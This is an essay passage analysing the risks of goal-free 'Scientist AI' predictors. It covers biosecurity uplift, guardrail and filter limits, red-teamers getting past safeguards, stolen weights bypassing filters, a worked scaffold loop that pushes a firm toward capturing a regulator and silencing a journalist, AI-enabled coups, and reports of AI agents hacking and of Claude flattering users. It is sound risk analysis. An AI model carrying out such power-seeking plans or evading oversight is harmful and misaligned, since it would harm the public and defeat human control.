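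The need for materials is a better obstacle. Participants in the trial had a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory to choose from, while an attacker would have to obtain equipment and supplies without attracting attention, and a predictor's answers can't produce them. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from NTI, a group that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, describes the gap between what AI can do on a computer and what happens in a laboratory as still a significant constraint. A predictor could help someone find a way round this obstacle, but companies and governments can also strengthen it without changing the AI, for example by checking who orders synthetic DNA.

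Any uplift measured in the trials is uplift over a search engine, because the comparison group always had the internet. Most of the relevant information is already online, and a predictor's advantage seems to be that its advice fits the particular problem. A search returns papers written for specialists, while a model can look at a photograph of a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this kind of troubleshooting as one way models already supply some tacit knowledge.

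### Who would try

The trials study novices because there are so many of them, but a few trained biologists could matter as much. Raising each of 200 novices' yearly chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 5,000 would add 0.038 expected successes a year. Raising the yearly chance for each of four experts from 1 in 100 to 1 in 50 would add 0.04, even though an expert's chance only doubles while a novice's rises twentyfold.

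Experts seem to benefit from AI. In a trial described in Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates wrote plans for catastrophic scenarios. Those with AI scored 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, though none of the plans was fully viable. Laboratory trials so far have used novices, so it is still unclear how much AI helps experienced biologists with lab work.

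There is very little evidence about how many people would attack. In September 2026, Anthropic reported five cases from the previous nine months in which people had used Claude for biological work with possible weapons applications. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes the users as scientists and says the company blocked the conversations. *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out that Anthropic did not claim any of them meant harm. The number of attackers could be lower than five, because all five cases may have been innocent, or higher, because the count leaves out anyone using another company's model or a downloaded one.

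The same article reports that in October 2026 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned that AI could change the threat from biological weapons. He added that the outcome he feared had not yet happened. The absence of attacks is somewhat reassuring, but the record so far would look much the same whether attacks happened once every 25 years or once every 500.

### Biological design models

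Biological design models such as Evo 2 are closer to being goal-free than language models are. They learn from data such as genomes and protein structures, then predict what a molecule will do or propose new molecules, with no preference about how the results would affect anyone.

Biological models affect how much harm a successful attack does, which is not what the trials try to estimate. Language models are often said to raise the floor, by helping people with little skill, while biological models raise the ceiling, by letting experts make something worse than nature has. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, points out that language-model agents can raise the ceiling too, because experts can use them to test far more designs. Suppose there is one successful attack every 25 years, and one success in 100 kills millions.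 An attack that kills millions then happens once every 2,500 years on average. If better designs raise the proportion that kill millions to one in 10, it happens once every 250 years, even though there are no more attackers and none of them is more likely to succeed.

Researchers have used a biological model to generate the whole genome of a working virus that infects bacteria, not people. Earlier, others took a tool meant to make drug molecules less toxic and used it to make them more toxic. The second case shows that the model's own preferences matter little, because both uses relied on the same knowledge of what makes a molecule toxic, and people chose how to apply it.

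Designs often fail in testing, so for now these models mostly help people who can do the testing. That may be why they have fewer safeguards than chatbots. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that rated 23 per cent of the highest-performing biological tools as having high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5 per cent were fully open source. Another study found that only 3 per cent of 375 tools had any safeguards.

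Some developers withhold their biological AI tools or publish only part of how they work. AISI and SecureBio tested how well this protects the tools. AISI explains in *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) that a withheld tool is less secure if someone can reconstruct it from public information. The test gave AI coding agents limited information about published tools, fixed amounts of time and computing power, and no internet access. According to the accompanying paper, *ReproBAIT* (2026), agents reproduced selected functions of the tools well, but none clearly reproduced the most complex ones. Some agents may have been partly remembering the tools from their training. Withholding therefore still protects the most advanced tools, but it may not for long.

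### Answering questions and taking actions

Many of the most alarming results of 2026 are about agents but are easily mistaken for evidence about question-answering systems. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, for example, did the hacking themselves. AISI tests this kind of ability on a simulated computer network, where a model has to complete a long series of actions with minimal human oversight.

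A predictor, which only answers questions, could tell a hacker whether a piece of code contains a flaw, but the hacker would still have to find the code, use the flaw and decide what to do next. A high score on AISI's test wouldn't show how much of a model's success came from knowledge that a predictor would also have and how much came from trying one action after another. Finding out would take an experiment in which people attack the same network with and without a predictor.

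The distinction also matters in biology. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* describes a benchmark that tests what agents can do rather than what they know. The agents matched or beat biologists with doctorates on well-documented technical procedures, but their results on more creative tasks were mixed. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) reports that language-model agents could choose biological design tools and begin to use them. An agent that operates such a tool spares its user from having to learn to run it, which someone using a predictor would still have to do.

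So a goal-free system probably gives less uplift than an agent of equal intelligence, and the agents' scores are a rough upper limit on what it adds. How much less depends on how much of the work the person can do, which is why experts are again the greater worry. (A person can also let a program do the work of asking and acting, which is the subject of the next section.)

### Restricting what people can ask

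Fornasiere and colleagues propose that a public Scientist AI answer only factual questions, and none about how people would behave. These limits would stop someone from simply asking for an expert's plan, but they would leave hazardous facts available, and a plan is largely made of facts. Even if the system answers only yes or no, 20 answers are enough to pick out one possibility from a million.

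Most of the protection therefore has to come from the filter, the second copy of the system that blocks harmful answers. A good filter is harder to specify than it looks. Suppose that 1 in 100,000 people who ask a certain question is planning an attack, and that the answer would raise the attacker's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 5,000. For a random person asking, the chance of a successful attack would rise from 1 in 10 billion to 1 in 500 million, or by 3.0 in log-odds. This exceeds the example limit of 0.5 given earlier, so LawZero's guardrail would block the answer for everyone, including the 99,999 of every 100,000 people who have good reasons to ask.

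If the designers instead define the harm as a successful attack by anyone in the world that year, its chance is 1 in 500. Giving one answer to one random person raises the log-odds of this by about a millionth, so the guardrail allows it. The guardrail would allow the same answer every time, yet if all 200 attackers got it, the expected rate of successful attacks would rise to once in 25 years. Neither definition is wrong. The designers have to decide how many scientists to turn away to stop one attacker, and the predictor's estimates don't settle that.

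Knowing who is asking makes it easier to decide which questions the system should answer. A vetted vaccine researcher is much less likely than a stranger to be planning an attack, so the system could answer more of the researcher's questions at the same level of risk. This supports Fornasiere and colleagues' view that access should be restricted and regulated.

An imperfect filter can still be worthwhile. If one stopped nine in ten of the 200 attackers from getting any help, the expected rate would be about once in 170 years instead of once in 25. Existing filters have improved. AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to get round one company's protections against biological misuse and, six months later, more than seven hours to get round another's. But they have found a way past the safeguards of every system they have tested.

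### Released and stolen weights

All these restrictions depend on the developer running the system. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers. Because the Scientist AI's filter is separate from the predictor, someone with the weights could run the predictor without it. They would also bypass the rules about what to ask, which apply to the public interface.

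Developers of ordinary language models can train refusals into the model itself, though AISI says that people can cheaply remove them. LawZero can't easily do this. Its predictor has to return its best estimate of whether a statement is true, so a thief can trust its answers as much as a doctor can. Training it to give false answers about dangerous chemistry would make it dishonest and give it something close to a preference about what people do with its answers.

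Leaving hazardous material out of the training data, as the makers of Evo 2 did with many viruses, fits the design better. The predictor would then be honestly uncertain about those subjects. AISI has seen early evidence that this can keep some harmful abilities out of a model while preserving useful ones, but says it is unclear how well it works in practice. A very capable predictor might work out some missing facts from related ones, and anyone with the weights could train it on the missing material.

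Even perfect security at one laboratory would only delay access to an unfiltered system. AISI estimated in its 2025 report that openly available models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Its more recent tests found a gap of four to seven months in hacking ability. The gap in biology may be different, and nobody has yet built a full Scientist AI for others to copy. But if the pattern holds, a predictor that is safe only behind a filter will have an unfiltered equivalent within about a year.

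AISI calls the interval an adaptation buffer because defenders can use it to prepare. The most useful preparations work no matter what an attacker has been able to ask the system. They include better vaccines, cleaner indoor air and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. In Britain, the government's guidance on those checks was still voluntary in October 2026.

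## How an operator can turn a predictor into something that pursues a goal

A filter can block a dangerous answer, but an operator may be able to get a dangerous result from answers that each look harmless. To do this, the operator runs the predictor inside a scaffold that repeatedly queries it about what would work best.

### The query loop

The operator writes down an aim, and the program lists possible actions, perhaps with the help of an ordinary language model. It asks the predictor how likely the aim is to come about if the operator takes each action. It then carries out the most promising one, or tells an employee to, adds what happened to a record and starts again. If *h* is the record so far and *G* is the aim, the program picks the action *a* that maximises

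P(*G* | *h*, *a*).

The predictor supplies only the probabilities. The rest of the program can be a few dozen lines long.

Suppose a firm that makes medical scanners runs such a program with the aim of still dominating its market in ten years. The program lists three possible steps. The predictor returns 0.30 for developing a better scanner, 0.45 for buying the main rival and 0.70 for gaining leverage over the agency that approves scanners, so the program picks the third step.

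Nobody at the firm asked for a captive regulator, and the predictor has no preference about whether the firm gets one. The 0.70 is its estimate of the probability that the firm keeps its market if it tries to gain a hold over the regulator. For example, the attempt might have a 0.8 probability of success. The firm could then delay its competitors' approvals, and would keep its market with a probability of 0.80. If the attempt failed, that probability would be 0.30. The overall probability is therefore 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.70.

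In later rounds, the program queries the predictor about which official to approach and what job to offer. If a journalist starts asking questions, that goes into the record too, and the most promising action may then be to persuade the newspaper's owner to drop the story. The firm ends up gaining influence, hiding it and resisting correction, much as a power-seeking AI agent would.

Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a system needs some persistent state to keep track of a goal. The predictor has none, but the scaffold provides it by storing the goal and the record.

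### Where the pull toward power comes from

The program picks plans that gain power because power helps with most aims and the program always takes the plan with the highest score. Suppose it lists 1,000 plans, ten of which involve gaining a hold over officials. If it chose at random, it would pick one of those ten 1 per cent of the time, but if they have the ten highest scores, it will pick one of them every time. With a different aim, such as getting a bridge built, the list would change, but plans to influence the officials who decide would often still rank near the top.

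An anti-corruption office could use the same probabilities to identify the firms that would gain most from a captive regulator, and monitor them. The predictor would report its probabilities without distortion in both cases.

A wider search is also more likely to find plans that nobody had in mind. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes an experiment in which a search program had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, without a part that engineers thought it needed. The program found a circuit that seemed to work, but the circuit was actually a crude radio picking up signals from nearby computers. The program had arrived at a radio only by keeping the designs that scored well.

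The scanner firm could tell its program to reject any step with more than a 5 per cent chance of being illegal. That would probably rule out bribery, but hiring retired inspectors, sponsoring the agency's conferences and helping to draft its technical standards are legal in many countries. If together they scored 0.62, the program would pick them. With enough rules, the best remaining plan might be to build a better scanner, but someone would have to think of them all in advance. The program would also tend to favour plans whose chance of being illegal the predictor had underestimated, for the same reason that the best-scoring drug candidate tends to do worse than its score predicts.

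### The tool AI debate

Long before today's language models, people argued about whether an AI could safely give advice without acting on it. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that it could in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of a group that worked on making superintelligent AI safe. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one, and has no goal that tricking the driver would serve.

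In Karnofsky's account, software first calculates which action would maximise some quantity. It then either explains the calculation to a person, which makes it a tool, or carries out the action, which makes it an agent. Programmers could separate the calculation from the action in nearly all existing software, so he expected that they could do the same with a far more intelligent system, and that the resulting tool would be much safer than an agent.

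Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied that this description left out most of the difficulty. A program can't examine every possible plan, so its answer depends on how it searches. People also can't check many of the answers. If a tool proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that would cure cancer, nobody could confirm by hand that the protein would fold as predicted. A tool designed to give people explanations they found satisfying would be optimising something about its users' minds.

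LawZero's design avoids the last problem because training does not reward the predictor for how users react. The predictor also does less than Karnofsky's tool, which both scores the options and searches for the best action. But someone who wants a plan still has to search for one, so Yudkowsky's concern about what a search might find applies to the scaffold instead of the predictor.

The blog post *Tools want to become agents* argues that the best plan for almost any goal would use the tool itself, since it is probably the most capable thing its user owns. The tool might therefore recommend that its user turn it into an agent, or consult it often and always follow its advice. Despite the title, this doesn't require the tool to want anything. In the query loop, "stop waiting for human approval" is one more action to score, and it will often score well because it saves time. A tool told to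 suggest a plan and stop would do exactly that, as one commenter objected, but the plan might still be to build an agent.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argued that people would choose agents over tools. Drivers want to reach their destination rather than just receive good directions, and a business that waits for humans to approve its AI's decisions will lose to one that doesn't. Gwern also thought agents would become more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to learn from and which experiments to run.

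The first prediction has come true, since most leading AI systems are now agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly explains that companies are making their AIs more agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. The second prediction is harder to judge. Language models acquired much of their knowledge by predicting fixed text, which suggests that a predictor could do most of the reasoning while a small program around it chose what to do. That would make a predictor more useful but also easier to turn into an agent.

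Eric Drexler offered a third view in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected advanced AI to develop as a collection of services, each doing a limited task such as translation or engineering design, with no need for a single agent in charge. But in a passage quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he says that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated". One reason for concern, according to *LLMs as a planning overhang*, is that language models used as tools give any later agent a ready-made planner, even if the models themselves don't threaten human survival.

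Karnofsky considered that people might build agents to gain power over their rivals. He argued that anyone so reckless would probably ignore theories of AI safety too, so the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This is sensible, but it means that a tool's safety depends on who controls it.

### What LawZero's safeguards can do

Bengio and colleagues accept that their predictor could become part of an agent. In 2025 they noted that a user could do this unintentionally, and that feeding new observations back in could make the combined system aware of its own situation. Their 2026 paper says that its guarantees "do not preclude" such a use. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio says that one of his aims is to explore how to build safe agents on this foundation.

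Bengio and colleagues' main safeguard is to put any agency in code that people can read, and they require every choice the scaffold makes to follow explicit, audited criteria. This is an advantage over a goal hidden in a neural network, because an auditor could find the scanner firm's aim in a single line of code. But the auditor would learn from that line only that the firm wants to keep its market, as most firms do, and would have to examine the plans as well.

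The guardrail can check those plans before anyone acts on them. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a scaffold proposes installing a software patch. The predictor first estimates the likely benefits and harms and how uncertain they are. *AI Safety* recommends combining these estimates with independent verification and operational controls.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* shows how the guardrail might handle a dangerous question. A user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin, and the predictor puts the probability at 55 per cent. The guardrail then estimates a 30 per cent chance that releasing this figure would lead to an outcome the designers listed as harmful, so the user gets no answer.

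Any sensible designer would put a deadly toxin on the list of harms. Fewer would think to include a regulator losing its independence, and those who did would find it hard to define. The predictor won't make up for what the designer leaves out because, as LawZero acknowledges, it can estimate whether an action breaks a moral principle but does not care about the principle.

The loop also runs many queries in a row, so the small risks that the guardrail allows can add up. Bengio and colleagues set a separate limit for the system's overall risk, and they allow the guardrail to take past queries into account. Considering past queries would not be enough if the guardrail still measured only the risk added by answering the latest one. It would also need to keep a running total of the risk.

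A program landing an aircraft can't just stop when the guardrail blocks a step. Bengio and colleagues say such uses need a cautious default action, which someone has to design for each case.

Fornasiere and colleagues suggest banning questions about people's behaviour from a public version. This would stop the scanner firm, whose questions all depend on what regulators, rivals and customers will do. But a strict ban would also block one of the researchers' own examples of a useful question, whether a policy would reduce carbon emissions, because the answer depends on how drivers and factory owners respond. Bengio and colleagues said in 2025 that technical measures alone could not deal with these risks, and called for laws and international treaties as well.

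### Choosing targets in Gaza

Military targeting shows how people can use a model's scores to pursue their own aims. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to choose people to bomb in Gaza. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and at one stage had marked as many as 37,000 people.

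According to these sources, officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to check that the target was a man. In an earlier check of several hundred names, the system had been right about 90 per cent of the time. If that rate held for all 37,000, the system had wrongly marked about 3,700 people.

The Israeli army disputes this account. It said that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts examined each target independently. The figures come from the officers' accounts.

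If those accounts are right, Lavender needed no preference about who lived or died. Commanders chose the score above which a person became a target. They also decided how many civilian deaths to allow in a strike, reportedly 15 or 20 for a junior militant. A lower cut-off would have produced more targets from the same scores. The case is good evidence that operators can use a scoring model to pursue a lethal aim. It is weaker evidence about how much difference the model made, because the army had other ways of finding targets and nobody outside it knows how many strikes it would have carried out without Lavender.

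American experience gives a clearer idea of how much labour such software can save. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University examined how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven, a system that combines sensor data and uses AI to help find targets. Maven appeared to let about 20 people match the work of a targeting team of about 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In both armies, people still carried out the strikes.

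### AI-enabled coups

Someone trying to take over a country usually needs help from many people, any of whom might refuse or warn others. Suppose a coup needs 200 officials and each has a 2 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is 0.98^200, or about 2 per cent. If software replaces 180 of them, the chance rises to 0.98^20, or about 67 per cent. The numbers are invented, and the calculation ignores how officials influence one another, but it shows why replacing staff could matter more than having a better plan.

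*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines this danger for AI systems that surpass the best human experts at tasks such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. It identifies three main risk factors. Leaders could deploy AI workers that are loyal only to them. Someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems that others trust. A small group could have exclusive access to AI capabilities that would help it seize power.

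AI systems that favour a particular person are mainly a danger from systems with goals, but a predictor without goals could also be dangerous if one person had exclusive access to it. A president who controlled the only copy could ask which judges would give way under pressure, which units would obey an illegal order and which day would be best to act. A scaffold could turn the answers into a schedule and send instructions to drones or police databases.

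A predictor would be less useful for a coup than a workforce of loyal agents. It can't command troops or run a ministry without a lot of other software, and investigators could read the plotters' aim in that software. But the plotters might be in charge of the investigators, and they might also control the guardrail. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson and colleagues, therefore recommends that several parties share access to the most powerful systems and that outsiders be able to see how governments and companies use them. The paper analyzes hypothetical coups rather than ones AI has already made possible.

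### When human attention limits the danger

The need for human approval limits how much harm a tool can do when it is used for aims that require a great many separate decisions, such as running a country's police force. A manager who spends ten minutes on each recommendation can approve about 48 in an eight-hour day, however many the program produces.

Requiring a person to read and approve plans is a much weaker limit if a few decisions are enough. The scanner firm's program could compare a million plans overnight and show the manager only the best one, which the manager could read in a few minutes and approve with one signature. A president planning a coup might have to make only a few dozen important choices.

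The limit also depends on how carefully people check. If Abraham's sources are right, one officer spending 20 seconds on each of 37,000 names would have finished in about 26 eight-hour days. At an hour per name, it would have taken about 18 years. Gwern warned that the more people trust a tool, the less they check its answers, and that the people overseeing American drones risked becoming rubber stamps.

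Human checks take up a larger share of the total time as the rest of a process gets faster. If the human step takes half the time, even an infinitely fast computer can only double the speed. Suppose a program takes one second to choose an action and a person takes ten minutes to approve it. Removing the person makes the process about 600 times as fast. Stock traders, hackers and armies that require human approval will therefore be under great pressure to drop it when their rivals don't require it.

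Human involvement may also stop improving the results. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves. Later, players mostly chose among moves that the computer suggested. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. At that point, removing the person improves the play, and a firm that saw the same pattern in its own decisions would have a good reason to stop checking them.

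Even Karnofsky expected people to give up some control over tools. He suggested that a tool's developers could let it collect more data on its own, skipping human checks on particular steps once experience had shown that those steps worked as intended. This is reasonable for a map or a search engine. But a good record on ordinary steps is weak evidence about a rare plan to gain power, which may be the first of its kind.

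A minimum time for each decision would help if operators couldn't waive it. Twenty officers working eight-hour days can check 160 targets a day if they must spend an hour on each, compared with 28,800 if they spend 20 seconds. But the commanders who want more targets usually decide how long a check should take.

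## Whether goal-free tools alone could leave people without control

The scanner firm and the coup plotters used a predictor to gain power over other people. People could also lose control of their institutions without anyone trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might happen as firms, governments and individuals each make sensible choices to rely on AI. It says this would not require any "deliberate or even agentic action by AIs". A permanent loss of control would be a catastrophe even if nobody died.

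In much of their scenario, though, AI does people's jobs, and a tool that only answers questions can't obviously do that.

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and these institutions need people to function. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason may matter more.

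A shop sells coffee because customers can pay for it, and most customers can pay because they have jobs. Pay for work has made up about 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. If AI did most of the work and governments didn't share out the profits, most people would lose their main income, and firms would have less reason to make what people want.

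Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator needs loyal police, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI profits to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and can more easily ignore its citizens. The comparison is suggestive, but Norway has had oil wealth for decades and is still a democracy. It had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil, so a lot may depend on a country's institutions when the new money arrives.

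Ideas also depend on people to survive. A movement that ruined everyone who joined it would usually die out with its members. But if AI systems wrote and recommended most of what people read, a harmful idea might last much longer.

One institution may not be able to make up for another's failure. If wages collapsed, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on a government that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues think people might stay rich while losing their influence, or might eventually be unable to afford land, energy and food.

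### Getting what people can measure

In 2019, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published an earlier version of this argument, *What failure looks like*, which depends less on people losing their jobs. He pointed out that machine learning is best at achieving goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign can use a model of Bob's behaviour to search for whatever will make him vote for Alice. It is much harder to help Bob work out whether voting for Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants, because trial and error can't answer that question.

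Christiano distinguishes, for example, between reducing reported crimes and preventing crime. Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year and victims report 600 of them. Better street lighting would prevent 100 burglaries, cutting reports to 540. Closing half the police stations would prevent none, but fewer victims would report, and reports would fall to 400. A police chief who asks a predictor which policy will reduce reported burglaries most will get an accurate answer and close the stations.

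Christiano expects people to fix such problems by choosing better measures, until the system becomes too complicated to fix by reasoning about it. He thinks people may never all agree that things have gone wrong, partly because they really will be getting richer.

A good predictor would help with some of this. The police chief could ask it how many burglaries each policy would prevent, and LawZero's design is meant to separate what is true from what somebody recorded. But the chief would have to want to know the answer, and a predictor can't determine which society Bob should want.

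The second part of Christiano's post is about AI systems that seek influence, which a goal-free system would not do. *The AI systems in part I of the story are NOT "narrow" or "non-agentic"*, a contribution to an online discussion of the post, rejects in its title the idea that the first part is about tools, though it can be read that way. So neither Christiano's scenario nor the one in *Gradual Disempowerment* shows by itself that goal-free tools would be enough to leave people without control.

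### When advice is better than judgement

A national health service, for example, might start using a goal-free predictor to help decide which patients to treat first, which drugs to buy and where to build hospitals. The predictor would return probabilities, and doctors and officials would decide what to do.

At first, officials treat the predictor as one opinion among several. But suppose it is right about 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions, the average official is right about 70 per cent, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 34 per cent of questions, and an official who always overrules the predictor will be wrong in 79 per cent of those disagreements.

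Some evidence of such a gap comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74 per cent, but the model alone scored 92 per cent. Presumably the doctors with access ignored a lot of good advice. These results may not hold for real patients, but a hospital manager could easily conclude from them that doctors should defer more to the model.

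People then have more to lose by going against the advice. If a patient dies, a doctor who followed the predictor can point to its record, while one who overruled it has to explain why. Insurers might charge more to cover hospitals where doctors often overrule it. Kulveit and colleagues, like Gwern, expect competition to put similar pressure on firms.

The health service could reach this point without any AI that acts by itself. The predictor only answers questions, and the pressure to follow its answers comes from managers, insurers, courts and rivals.

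### Do people lose their skills?

Doctors and officials who rarely make their own judgements may get worse at making them. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for bowel growths that could turn into cancer. AI tools mark possible growths on the screen during the procedure, so they are close to being goal-free tools.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviewed a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues of 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four centres performed without AI. In the three months before the centres introduced an AI tool, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of patients. In the three months afterwards, they used the tool for only some patients, and found an adenoma in 22.4 per cent of those they examined without it.

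The study compared two periods, so something other than the AI may have changed. Zhou notes that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which could have lowered the rate, but more of them were men, which should have raised it because men have more adenomas. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the fall in the average number of adenomas found per patient was not statistically significant, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. But the average did fall, from 0.54 to 0.43, so the result is uncertain rather than reassuring.

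A newer trial in Norway found no significant loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used an AI tool. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of patients before and 27.2 per cent after. The less experienced doctors found one in 31.9 per cent before, 39.5 per cent with the tool and 36.3 per cent after. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate changed significantly from before to after.

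The trial included so few doctors that it could have missed a moderate loss. Its results for the experienced doctors are compatible with a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The tool also hadn't helped those doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it much. A predictor far better than its users might affect them differently.

There is more evidence about people who are still learning. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people fraction problems to solve with or without an AI assistant, then took the assistant away without warning. In the better controlled of two experiments, people who had used the assistant solved 71 per cent of the final problems, and the others solved 77 per cent. Those who said they had mainly asked it for answers solved 65 per cent,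 and those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent. People chose how to use the assistant, so asking for answers rather than hints may not have caused this difference. The experiment also lasted only about 15 minutes.

Longer use may have similar effects. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study of 26,811 Chinese secondary-school students over 30 months, which estimated that using AI raised their homework scores but lowered their closed-book exam scores. *Brainrot* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin, with only 52 participants, in which novice programmers who had AI help ended up worse at reading and debugging code. But *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* also mentions a study in which AI helped people at the time and did not make them worse afterwards.

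*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) argues that a calculator takes over a narrow step and leaves the student to work out what to calculate, while generative AI can take over the reasoning as well. A predictor that answers any factual question is somewhere in between. It won't write a student's essay, but the student can use it to check whether each step of a proof is correct.

An institution can lose a skill even if none of its members do. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop investing in abilities that they think AI will soon replace. Suppose a health service has 1,000 doctors who can diagnose rare diseases unaided, spread evenly over 30-year careers, and it stops training new ones. Even if every doctor keeps the skill until retirement, 500 will be left after 15 years and none after 30. Colonoscopy studies that last a few months or years are too short to detect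 this kind of loss. The health service would lose the skill because it stopped training doctors, without any AI having to act.

### When approval becomes a formality

By this stage, a doctor or minister still signs every decision but is less and less able to disagree. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how people treat advice on questions they can't answer themselves. They asked participants about obscure details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and let them decline to answer any question. For the advice, they deliberately used an AI model that nearly always got these questions wrong.

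In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44 per cent of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined only 3 per cent. In another, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28 to 10 per cent, while average confidence rose from about 30 to 76. Paying people for accuracy helped only a little. When participants could gain or lose money and saw a reminder before every question, those with AI declined 8 per cent of questions, compared with 41 per cent for those without.

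Answering film trivia for small payments is very different from making decisions as a minister. A calibrated predictor would also have given low probabilities to all the possible answers, which might have prompted more people to say they didn't know. But the experiments show that people may stop noticing their own ignorance when an answer is available, which would matter most when the predictor was confidently wrong.

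The best evidence from everyday use is about Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for those that could leave users with false beliefs or in which users let Claude make moral judgements or important personal decisions for them. Two of the four researchers also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

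Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 per cent of those about health, and under 1 per cent of those about software. Some users asked Claude what to say at each step of a romance and sent its messages word for word, and some of them later regretted it.

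These figures are rough. The classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale had only four levels, so a case rated "moderate" could be mild. A single conversation also rarely shows what the user did next. The most common source of false beliefs was flattery, in which Claude confirmed users' suspicions about other people or their grand ideas about themselves. A predictor that nobody had trained to please people would have no incentive to flatter them.

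People could still hand their decisions to an honest predictor, since this starts with what they ask it. Sharma and colleagues point out that losing a skill isn't always disempowering. A sailor who can't navigate by the stars but has GPS can still choose where to go. The loss matters when people need the skill to see what is happening or to act on their own values. A health minister who can't tell whether a hospital plan is good has lost a more important skill.

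Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to ask AI what laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law says. They also expect that people reviewing an AI's decisions may need other AI systems to help them. At that stage, if people trust these tools, a parliament could hold every debate and vote it holds now without having much effect on the result, even if the tools have no goals of their own.

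### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Some forecasts change what they predict, as did the forecast that started a run on a bank. Machine-learning researchers call this performative prediction. If many institutions plan around the same forecasts, the effect can extend to a whole society.

Suppose a predictor forecasts how many of every 100 school-leavers in a town will stay there as adults. Employers, shops and the education ministry invest more in towns with good forecasts, which gives people more reason to stay. If the forecast is *f*, the number who actually stay is

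*y* = 10 + 0.8*f*.

A forecast of 50 is correct, because 10 + 0.8 × 50 = 50. If the predictor mistakenly forecasts 40, investment falls and 42 people stay. The forecast then appears to be off by only 2, although 50 people would have stayed if the forecast had been 50. An inspector who checked its accuracy would find little error, and the eight people who left would probably blame the town rather than the forecast.

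If developers retrain the predictor every year and it forecasts the latest result, the forecasts will be 40, 42, 43.6 and so on, taking 11 years to get within one of 50. Juan Perdomo and colleagues, who gave the idea its standard mathematical form in 2020, proved that repeated retraining converges if the world does not respond too strongly to the predictions. Here, that means the 0.8 must be less than 1. If it were more than 1, each year's error would be bigger than the last.

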